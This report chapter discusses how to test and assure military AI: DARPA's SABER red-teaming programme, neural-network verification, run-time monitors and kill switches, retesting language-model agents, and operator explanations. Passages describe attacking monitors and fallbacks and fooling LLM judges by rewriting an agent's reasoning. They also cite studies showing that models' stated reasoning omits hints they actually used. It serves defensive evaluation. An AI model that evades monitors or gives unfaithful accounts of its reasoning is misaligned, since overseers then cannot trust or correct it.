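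SABER is meant to narrow that gap with two nine-month exercises, each with four one-week experiments. In the first exercise, the red team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it will try to make drones fail their missions. The red team will receive no passwords or model parameters beforehand. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that earlier work focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the data used for retraining.

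DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each of the three measures matters. DARPA expects the score to rise by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of an exercise.

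The red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are one third each, and the attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 8 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.8. If T and C are both 0.5, the score is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. Cutting time and cost by just over half would raise the score by 40 per cent, to 2.33, but the vehicle would still travel at 8 kilometres an hour. Faster and cheaper attacks are a threat, but a risk owner should ask for P, T and C separately.

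DARPA appears to have published plans for SABER but no exercise results, and the contracts are recent. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24-month schedule began with the BAE award, the first exercise would end in February 2027 and the second in November 2027. Even then, outsiders may not learn much, because DARPA must approve anything participants publish.

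The programme excludes generative AI, so language models need separate attack tests. It also excludes attacks that bypass the AI, such as taking direct control of the steering, so systems still need ordinary cybersecurity testing. It will not improve the systems it attacks, although their teams will get feedback. A programme that commissions its own attack test should therefore budget for repairs and for a second attack by people who know what was repaired. Repeating the original attack would only show whether the developers had blocked that particular attack.

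Even a well-funded red team has to guess what the enemy will do. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this as a limitation of attack testing and recommends repeating the tests with varied attacks as testers learn more about the system.

### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated range. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A very small network might be:

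y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that a and b are sensor readings between 0 and 1, and that y must never exceed 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, works out a range for each part separately. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(b − a), so y is at most 2. This bound neither proves nor disproves the requirement. In fact y cannot reach 2, because a would have to exceed b by 1 while b exceeded a by 1.

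Splitting the problem into two cases gets rid of the impossible combination:

- If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If b is at least as large as a, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every possible input falls into at least one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the network meets its requirement.

If the limit had been 0.9, a verification tool could have returned a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0. With a and b chosen at random, y exceeds 0.9 only 1 per cent of the time, so 59 random trials would find no counterexample about 55 per cent of the time.

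Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Practical tools therefore use bounds to settle as much as they can, and split cases only where the bounds are too loose.

#### Collision-avoidance networks and the verification competition

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its lookup table took up about 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it using far less memory. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. It scored five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

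In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a method called Reluplex and used it to check these networks. They proved, for example, that within stated ranges a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They found counterexamples to some other properties, and some checks ran out of time. This was a considerable advance, but these networks were tiny compared with computer-vision models.

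Researchers now compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest one, held in Lisbon, which compared the tools' speed and their ability to handle larger problems. The organisers ran every tool themselves on standard hardware, using settings supplied by the tool's developers. In the previous edition, participants had to choose their settings before the organisers released the final test sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). This rule serves the same purpose as sealing the test data in a military trial.

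A competition result helps a buyer choose a tool, but it does not show that the tool can handle the buyer's own network. The buyer should ask for a time-limited trial on that network to see how many of the required properties the tool proves, disproves or leaves undecided.

#### What a proof leaves open

The main question is whether the proven property is the one that matters. A tool might prove that no change of one unit per pixel alters the vehicle detector's answer on a particular image. But the silent detector, which never marks anything, has this property for every image. The army wants the detector to mark military vehicles, and nobody can write that as a formula over pixels. Arief and colleagues similarly describe formal verification tools as sources of evidence that still need a specification.

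Such a proof also covers only one image and small changes to it. Proofs for 1,000 images do not cover the next one, and a change of one unit per pixel poorly represents the effect of a camouflage net, a shadow or a different camera angle.

A network can also give acceptable advice at each moment while the aircraft still collides, for example if the aircraft keeps changing direction. VNN-COMP checks properties of the network alone, but Sasaki (2026) reports on another competition that checks a network together with the system it controls, as that system moves over time. A proof about the whole system is closer to what a safety case needs, but it depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, which somebody has to compare with real flights.

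The proof applies to one version of the network under stated assumptions. Retraining changes the parameters, so the team has to run the proof again. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, the team also has to account for rounding in the drone's computer.

The Department of Defense warns that formal methods need expensive specialists and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. These methods are therefore most useful for small control networks and conventional software, including software that limits an AI component while it is running.

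### Limiting the system at run time

Run-time assurance places a simpler, separately verified monitor around an AI component. The monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a set limit and, if so, switches control to a fallback that engineers already trust. It can do this without any information about how the component reaches its decisions.

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 works on this principle, although the component it overrides is usually a human pilot:

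1. **Monitor.** The system continually predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
2. **Switch.** If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control. It waits until almost the last moment, so that it does not interrupt normal low flying.
3. **Fallback.** The system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

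The F-16 fleet has used the system since 2014, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In a 2016 case, a student lost consciousness during a turn.

The army could protect its drone in a similar way. Suppose the drone is descending at speed v, the fallback takes t seconds to respond, and it then slows the descent at a rate of a. The height lost before the drone stops descending is:

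h = vt + v² / 2a

At 10 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 5 metres per second squared, the drone loses 5 + 10 = 15 metres of height. The monitor must therefore switch at 25 metres to keep the drone at least 10 metres above the mapped ground. At 20 metres per second, the drone loses 50 metres, so the monitor must switch at 60 metres.

An engineer can trace every part of this calculation to a requirement, which is impossible for the learned steering program. But the limit is reliable only if its assumptions are true. If a heavy load reduces a to 3, a drone descending at 10 metres per second loses almost 22 metres and stops about 3 metres above the ground. If the map leaves out a 12-metre tree, the drone may hit it even when the monitor works as designed. A larger margin would help, but the monitor would then interrupt more safe low flights.

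Testers therefore need to check the monitor, the switch and the fallback separately and together, including with false sensor readings. They should also report how often the monitor steps in. A steering program that triggers it every five minutes may be safe but of little use for surveillance.

#### The X-62A's flight record

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. It carries safety pilots, and if the aircraft exceeds set limits, conventional software on board can disconnect the experimental controller and return control to them. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. Across 21 test flights up to September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the aircraft flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the Air Force says the safety pilots did not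 need to take over.

This record supports one of the Department of Defense's claims for run-time assurance, that testers can try more ambitious behaviour and change the software quickly because a fault in the experimental part need not destroy the aircraft. It is much weaker evidence that the AI was safe by itself. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, that would only rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, an intervention rate above about 13 per cent of flights. The flights also had a trained pilot in the cockpit as the last safeguard, which an uncrewed combat aircraft would not have.

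#### When there is no safe fallback

A fallback works only if a safe action is available. An aircraft with clear sky above it can usually climb, but a drone flying beneath friendly helicopters might climb into one. Stopping can also be dangerous, as the collision with the Navy's stalled drone boat showed. The Military Aviation Authority mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches as possible safeguards for systems that keep adapting in flight. A kill switch that stops a drone's motors may be a good choice over an empty range, but over a village the falling drone could hit people.

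Enemies can also exploit the fallback. If a drone flies home whenever it loses satellite navigation, an enemy who jams the signal can end the mission without defeating the AI. A red team should therefore attack the monitor as well as the model.

The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. Height above the ground is an easy case, because an altimeter measures it independently of the steering program. No instrument on the drone directly measures whether a target is a troop carrier or a bus, so the monitor would need its own model to recognise vehicles. That model would be as hard to verify as the detector and might make the same mistakes.

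A monitor can still keep an armed drone inside a set area, stop it from attacking after a set time, or block attacks on targets with low confidence scores. These limits reduce the number of people at risk. But if a bus drives into the permitted area at the permitted time and the detector labels it a troop carrier with high confidence, the attack will pass all three checks.

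## Testing language models and agents, and testing again after changes

The vehicle detector does one job and stays the same until somebody retrains it. Suppose the brigade adds an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each morning, the assistant reads the detector's marks and the patrol reports, checks a map database and a weather feed, and recommends where the drone should fly. It also keeps notes from day to day. The assistant is an agent because it has tools and a memory and chooses its own steps.

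A tester can still count the assistant's successes and failures. But it is harder to decide what counts as a success, and a result can go out of date even if nobody changes the software.

### Why the earlier methods lose force

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the assistant tries 50 planning problems once each and solves 40. It may have an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem, or it may always solve the same 40 and fail the other 10. Running each problem five times would show which is true. In the first case, the assistant would solve about 16 problems on all five attempts, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. In the second, it would solve 40. The brigade would have to check every answer in the first case, but in the second it could avoid giving the assistant the kinds of problem it fails on.

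Repeated runs measure consistency but, like video frames of the same tank, they do not count as independent trials.

Errors also build up over long tasks. If an assistant gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils its recommendation, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time on a 20-step task and 37 per cent of the time on a 100-step task. Real agents do not follow this calculation exactly, because they sometimes repair a mistake and sometimes build on it. The tester therefore has to run whole tasks, including the longest ones the brigade expects to set.

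Grading is harder too. A tank is either in the picture or not, but two good staff officers could choose different flight plans. Graders also have to check how an assistant produced its plan, because an assistant that opened a forbidden file to produce a sensible plan has still failed.

### The assumptions behind 240 testing practices

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) identify eight assumptions, in four groups, behind existing test methods, and argue that all eight hold less well for agents. They drew on 240 practices from 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and on interviews with about a dozen specialists.

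| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It works out new sequences of actions to reach its goal |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay as tested | Users can add tools and further agents later |
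| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results from a stable process | Early variation affects later steps, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
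| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | It adapts, works fast and delegates tasks |

One of their invented scenarios shows how this could affect a navy. An agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships, using radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports. It chooses which sources to query based on where it estimates the picture has gaps. If a tester simulates worse weather, the agent may also query different sources. If the picture then gets worse, the tester cannot easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused it.

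The agent also carries the picture from one watch to the next, and mixes its own inferences with what the sensors observed. Suppose it infers on Monday that a faint contact is a fishing boat. By Thursday, an officer may believe that somebody confirmed it. The inference may also affect which ships the agent queries next. Yet the software version has not changed, so current practice does not require a retest. The navy could freeze the agent's memory as it was on the day of the test, but then the agent could not do the job the navy bought it for.

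Richard and colleagues' main conclusion is that even if an assurance case has clear claims and accurate test results, the argument connecting them fails because the fielded agent no longer resembles the one tested.

### The narrower claims that tests might support

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims for the first three groups and look for methods that could support each one.

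Three of them deal with specifiability. The first is that trust is limited to a stated role and context, much as a design domain limits it for the vehicle detector. Developers of self-driving cars already work this way, although weather and road types are easier to list than an enemy's options. The second is that testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, which requires a record of every step. The third is that software checks each high-consequence action against written rules before the action takes effect. For the brigade's assistant, a rule could block any flight order that lacks an officer's approval. Like other run-time limits, this rule could not establish whether the flight was a good idea.

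The second claim has a practical difficulty, because somebody has to read all those steps. Developers often give the job to another language model, but Richard and colleagues cite several reasons for caution. In the first benchmark that used expert labels to test such judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions can change a judge's verdict even if the instructions still mean the same thing. When researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions alone, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. A tester can use a model to pick out suspicious runs, but people should grade the runs that decide whether the system passes.

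The three stability claims are that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can trace the change to a cause and judge whether it was warranted, and that they can correct it in time. Correction is difficult once information has spread. If a supposed fishing boat turns out to be a warship, somebody has to correct the operational picture and every summary, plan and other agent's memory that relied on it.

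The last four claims cover groups of agents. Testers would have to show that confidence in the individual agents carries over to the group, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect capabilities or goals that emerge only in the group. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models and got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent when attacking either one alone. The result shows that two models can be unsafe together even if each passes its own tests, although the percentages do not transfer to a military system, which would not be assembled by an attacker.

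Richard and colleagues single out some of the ten as within reach if the methods mature: the limited role, the checks on steps, the enforceable rules and a measured range of variation between runs. None of these covers how several agents behave together, which programmes such as Agent Network need covered.

### Objections to the argument

The first assumption in the table matters less than it appears from the argument. A tester can draw real planning problems at random, run each through the whole system and have experts grade the results, without listing every possible action. The calculation that gave 59 trials for the detector works for any system, as long as the trials are independent and resemble future use. For an agent, the main difficulties are meeting those two conditions and grading the results.

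Designers can also remove some of the properties that make test results go out of date. If the brigade wipes the assistant's notes every night and fixes its list of tools, last month's test results stay relevant for longer. But the assistant would forget that a bridge was down, and a clerk would have to enter it again each morning. A programme should work out what memory, new tools and delegation each add to the mission, and weigh that against the extra testing they require. Memory is probably worth the extra testing for the warships' shared picture, but it may not be for a daily flight plan.

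The evidence behind the review is also limited. Richard and colleagues inferred the effects of agents from descriptions of the systems and the test methods, and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solutions, and that public documents contain little about what experienced testers do informally. They chose their interviewees through personal relationships. Many of the proposed remedies are in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The review is best read as a list of questions to ask about a system rather than a finding that any particular system is unsafe.

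The most serious gap in Richard and colleagues' work is human supervision. They identify the assumption that an operator can control the system, but do not assess how to test it. They explain that testing it requires experiments with people, which the documents they reviewed do not cover, and that a tester cannot tell whether operators trust a system the right amount until somebody has measured how well it performs. Yet governments rely on human supervision more than on anything else when they defend these systems in public.

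### Common test platforms in America and Britain

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common test harness, which is software that connects to an AI system, gives it tasks and scores the results. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, reports that the agencies want it to work with any contractor's AI without systematically favouring particular vendors. They also want it to simulate failing networks, run automated attacks, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

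That last comparison can change a buying decision. Suppose analysts alone solve 70 of 100 problems, the AI alone solves 85, and analysts using the AI solve 78. Testing the AI alone would overstate the performance the army would get, and comparing the team only with unaided analysts would not show that the team does worse than the AI alone.

ExecutiveGov adds that the project, called Mystic Depot, needs methods for creating benchmarks at unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The benchmarks should be hard to game and adapt as models change. Bids closed on 24 March, and the unit does not appear to have announced a winner or published any results.

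If a common harness gives every model the same standard tools, its scores may not predict how a model performs inside a contractor's product, and buyers will have to manage this weakness. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the software around a group of agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model did. Testing the complete product is more informative for fielding, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model or the surrounding software produced the result.

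Britain's AI Model Arena is for an earlier stage, when the ministry is choosing between suppliers. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) describes a pilot platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. In *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), the contractor Advai explains that it designs tests with the customer, suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, and every model undergoes the same tests. Leaderboards then show the results. Advai claims that organisations can evaluate up to 20 times more models than in a traditional pilot, in half the time, but it is describing its own product.

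Picking the winner from many entries rewards luck, as does submitting 20 versions of one detector. Suppose 100 detectors would each find 80 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and the arena tests each one on 200 vehicles. If their results were independent, the top scorer would find about 87 per cent by luck. Real models tend to miss the same vehicles, which makes the effect smaller, but the ministry should still retest the top scorers on fresh data.

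The Defence AI Centre says that fuller testing will follow before deployment, but also that the arena will ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive reviews. A buyer is safer relying on the first statement. The centre aimed to have the arena live by March 2026 but does not appear to have published results since.

Other efforts could supply parts of what these platforms need. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, will grade models on data that is not otherwise available. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a realistic network, run during a two-week National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants and about 1,500 virtual machines. The researchers tested a network sensor rather than a language model, and network problems cut off some of the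 sensor's data.

### Language models in the Iran campaign and Agent Network

The US military has already used a language model in war without waiting for these platforms. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's targeting software, Maven Smart System, to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

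A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had reviewed them around the clock, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. Whether that is enough depends on how many people took part and how much had already been checked. The speed also doesn't show how accurate the list was. If 1 per cent of the targets had been wrong, the first day's list would have contained 10 errors.

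The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate. It could estimate one by having a separate team check a random sample of the targets against all the evidence now available. As with the claim about buses, 299 correct targets in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong. The team would also need to know what Claude contributed to each target, since analysts and other software were involved.

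Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but argue that the department has not built the ability to evaluate what it adopts. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, and answering general-knowledge questions is very different from working from intelligence reports supplied by a targeting system. The figures are a reason to test the targeting system itself, but they do not estimate its error rate.

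On 25 June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting.

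Even if a commander makes every decision, the agents can influence those decisions through what they leave out. If the agents find 50 possible targets and display three, a test that grades only those three would miss a better option ranked fourth, or a report of nearby civilians that an agent never opened. Testers should give the system cases in which the important facts are already known, then count how often those facts reach the commander.

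In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues on theoretical grounds that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot reliably solve tasks that need more. An agent can partly avoid this limit by passing calculations to ordinary software, such as a route planner. The argument is therefore more useful as advice to testers, who should make tasks steadily larger until performance falls, than as a reason for caution.

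The number of agents is a more immediate problem. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon teams are starting to use agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that specialists built dozens of prototypes, some involving AI bots, beside staff at US Transportation Command during the Iran war. Working next to users is a good way to find faults early, but if staff come to depend on a prototype, it can become part of operations without anyone deciding to field it.

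The department set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

### Deciding what counts as a change

A retesting plan should start with a list of changes and the tests each one triggers. The list for the brigade's assistant might be as follows.

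| Change | Does the version record reveal it? | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates or replaces the model | Only if the supplier announces it | Test every claim again and repeat the attack tests |
| Somebody adds a tool, data source or agent | Yes, if the brigade controls connections | Test the whole assembly, with attacks through the new connection |
| Somebody edits the standing instructions | Yes, if the brigade controls them | Run the regression tests |
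| Notes build up in memory | No | Compare with a copy that has the original memory |
| The brigade moves, or the enemy changes tactics | No | Check the design domain and run new field trials |

The case in the first row will become more common. The British government announced a £3.1 million contract with the company Arondite on 2 December 2026, and LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that the ministry will be able to switch between suppliers' models without replacing the systems underneath. Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* says the project should help move AI rapidly into front-line use. Being able to switch could prevent dependence on one supplier, but a new model can still behave differently even if it works with the same systems. Contracts should require suppliers to announce every update and keep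 the old version available during the retest.

Testing everything after every small edit would be wasteful. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing an arrangement from American medical regulation, in which the regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. The risk owner might allow weekly map updates if the assistant passes its regression tests, but require a full review for a new model.

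### Regression tests for a system that varies

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The tester can often compare old and new outputs directly when testing ordinary software, but two runs of the same version of the assistant may differ, so the tester first has to measure the normal variation. Richard and colleagues recommend running each task repeatedly with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory.

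Suppose the old version solved 90 of 100 problems and the new one solves 84. If the two were equally good, a drop at least that large would happen about one time in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 90 to 85 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 540 problems for each version. Giving both versions the same problems usually reduces the number needed. A brigade that can run only 100 problems will catch large failures but miss many small ones, and it should state this limit in its report.

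Rules that the assistant must never break should have their own tests, because a better average score could hide a violation, such as a flight over a hospital. The regression set should also include every serious failure from earlier trials or service.

### Monitoring in service

Some changes appear only in use, so the brigade has to watch what the assistant does as well as what it recommends. The brigade should log each run's inputs, sources, tool calls and memory. Suppose the assistant normally checks the weather feed in 95 per cent of runs, but did so in only 14 of the last 20. A count that low would occur by chance in about one in 3,000 sets of 20 runs, so somebody should investigate, even if all 20 plans looked sensible.

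Too many false alarms would make the monitoring useless. With 50 independent indicators, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, at least one would go off on about 40 per cent of days. Monitoring can also miss a gradual decline if the baseline moves. If the monitor compares each week only with the one before and raises an alarm only for drops of at least five percentage points, the success rate could fall by two points a week for ten weeks without an alarm.

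A fixed reference avoids the second problem. Richard and colleagues propose keeping a frozen twin, a copy with the same model, settings and starting memory as the certified system, and giving it a sample of live tasks. If the outputs of the twin and the fielded assistant differ by more than their normal variation, accumulated memory is a likely cause. An expert still has to examine the difference, because it may be an improvement that comes from the fielded assistant having the bridge closure in its memory. To diagnose a failure, the team can replay a run with its recorded inputs, then change one item of memory at a time.

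US Army Cyber Command already uses a simple form of supervised fielding. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents if necessary, and gradually let them do more on their own. A person is still involved in all of the work. This is a sensible way to start, but for the checks to serve as test evidence, the command should decide in advance what level of performance would lead it to increase or reduce an agent's autonomy. Otherwise, after a few good weeks, it could give an agent more autonomy on tasks the agent has rarely attempted.

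### Expiry dates and withdrawal

Evidence about an agent should have an expiry date, even if nobody reports a change. Richard and colleagues call for defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, but nobody has established how long the evidence stays valid. One cautious rule is to rely on the evidence for no longer than the period of accumulated memory the tests covered. If testers examined the assistant with up to 30 days of notes, the approval would expire on day 30 unless the brigade cleared the notes or tested the assistant with older ones. A change listed above, or an unexplained alarm, would end the approval sooner.

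When the approval expires, the assistant should by default stop making recommendations until somebody renews it. If it keeps running, a busy headquarters has little reason to arrange the test. In an emergency, the risk owner could grant a short written extension that lists the untested changes. The Pentagon's target of adopting new models within 30 days makes stopping by default more important, since each new model would otherwise operate under an approval based on its predecessor.

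More people should be able to stop the assistant than to restart it. Any operator who sees a dangerous output should be able to suspend the assistant at once, without first proving that it is faulty. The duty officer can keep it suspended while the team investigates. After seeing the new test results, the risk owner decides whether to return it to service or withdraw it permanently. An independent assessor should be able to recommend withdrawal directly to the risk owner. American programmes need to record for themselves who holds these roles because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars but does not identify the office responsible for it.

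Switching off the assistant does not remove its earlier mistakes. Its recommendations may already be in tomorrow's orders or in another agent's memory, so the team has to trace and correct them. The brigade should practise this, and also spend a day planning flights by hand. If the staff can no longer plan without the assistant, the risk owner will find it very hard to withdraw the system when the evidence justifies it.

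## Giving operators explanations and testing whether they help

One of the army's claims for the vehicle detector requires analysts to reject at least 90 per cent of its false marks. A supplier might offer to meet this claim by displaying a reason beside each mark. The reason could help an analyst notice a mistake, but it could also make the mistake more convincing.

### How the main methods work and fail

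A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the model's score. One way to make one is to cover each part in turn and rerun the model. Suppose the detector gives a truck a score of 0.92. Covering the cab with a grey square lowers the score to 0.45, while covering the track beside the truck lowers it only to 0.88. The map therefore shows the cab in red and the track in pale blue.

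This method can miss important features. If the cab and the cargo bed are each enough to produce a high score, covering either one changes little and the map highlights neither. A map also shows which parts of the image affect the score, but not why. A red patch on the front of a bus could reflect the shape of the bonnet or glare on the windscreen. Some maps barely depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of image models with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps.

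Feature scores divide a model's output among its inputs, which suits models that use a short list of facts. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a vehicle is military from its length and whether it is in a convoy. With neither fact, the estimate is 0.2. The length alone raises it to 0.5, the convoy alone to 0.4, and both together to 0.9. The length therefore adds 0.3 if the program receives it first and 0.5 if second, an average of 0.4. The convoy adds an average of 0.3. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full rise of 0.7.

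The designer has to choose what to assume when a fact is missing, and the values depend on that choice. They also describe only the program, so a high value for "convoy" does not show that vehicles in convoys are usually military.

A third method is to show operators similar past cases. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, describes a tool by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare that shows radiologists example scans with and without a collapsed lung. In a user study, the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. Predicting its answers could help them work out when the algorithm will fail, but the result does not show that they diagnosed more patients correctly. For the vehicle detector, the method could fail if the software matched images by their muddy backgrounds, or if a past case had the wrong label.

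An analyst may also want to know what would change the answer. For example, the software might report that a vehicle would score 0.4 instead of 0.8 without the tube on its roof, and would get no box. The analyst can then check whether the tube is a gun or a drainpipe. But the smallest change that reverses an answer is often a set of scattered pixel changes that nobody can see, as in an attack test. Designers therefore have to limit the search to changes that mean something to a person.

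Such explanations would also show an enemy how to hide vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider security, privacy and intellectual property when they give people insight into a system. If those concerns rule out full visibility, teams should find another way to give people sufficient understanding.

Confidence scores do not explain an output, but they can help an analyst decide which outputs to examine closely. Suppose 40 of 200 outputs are wrong and the analyst has time to examine 60. If the 60 outputs with the lowest scores include 30 of the errors, the analyst could catch all 30. If the scores are uninformative, those 60 outputs will include only about 12 errors. Confidence scores can fail as a guide when conditions change, as they did in the Air Force's experimental targeting program, which reported high confidence while being mostly wrong.

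A language model can give reasons for its answer, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, so they may not match what produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time. Newer models may behave differently, so a tester has to check the model the army is buying.

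Suppose the brigade's planning assistant writes that it chose a northern route because of cloud in the south. The tester can replay the run several times with clear skies there. If the assistant keeps recommending the northern route, the cloud probably wasn't the main reason. The tester can also check the log to see whether the assistant opened the weather feed, since it can't have used the feed without opening it.

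### Telling a true explanation from a persuasive one

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what affected the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. To test a heat map for faithfulness, a tester can cover the tenth of each image that the map marks reddest, then cover a random tenth instead. If the model's score falls by an average of 0.35 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, the map identifies regions that affect the model's output. If it falls by 0.05 both times, the map is no better than random selection at finding those regions.

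Faithful explanations that look implausible are often the most useful. A saliency map that highlights the dirt track instead of the vehicle looks wrong to an analyst, and gives them good reason to doubt the detection. A supplier who chooses between explanation methods by asking analysts which maps they like may discard the method that exposes this fault.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations using an assistant that teaches chess concepts. They conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality or correctness. They also criticise the usual study design, which compares a new explanation with no explanation and asks users for their opinions. Almost any explanation could be rated better than none. They recommend that researchers focus more on explanations that people can act on.

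A trial of the vehicle detector should therefore have three groups of analysts. One group sees no explanations, another sees real heat maps, and the third sees sham maps taken from other images and shifted to cover the detection box. If the sham maps raise acceptance of detections as much as the real ones do, the maps are increasing analysts' trust without helping them judge whether a detection is correct.

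### Calculating whether reliance improves

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats reliance as a choice to accept or reject each AI recommendation. People are more likely to accept a recommendation when their trust in the system exceeds their confidence in themselves. But a high acceptance rate is good only if the recommendations they accept are correct.

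Suppose an AI system gives 200 answers, 160 right and 40 wrong, and that when operators reject an answer, they correct it if it was wrong and introduce an error if it was right. This is always the case when there are only two possible answers, such as "military vehicle" and "other", because rejecting one means choosing the other.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 150 | 156 |
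| Right answers rejected and lost | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong answers rejected and corrected | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final answers | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |

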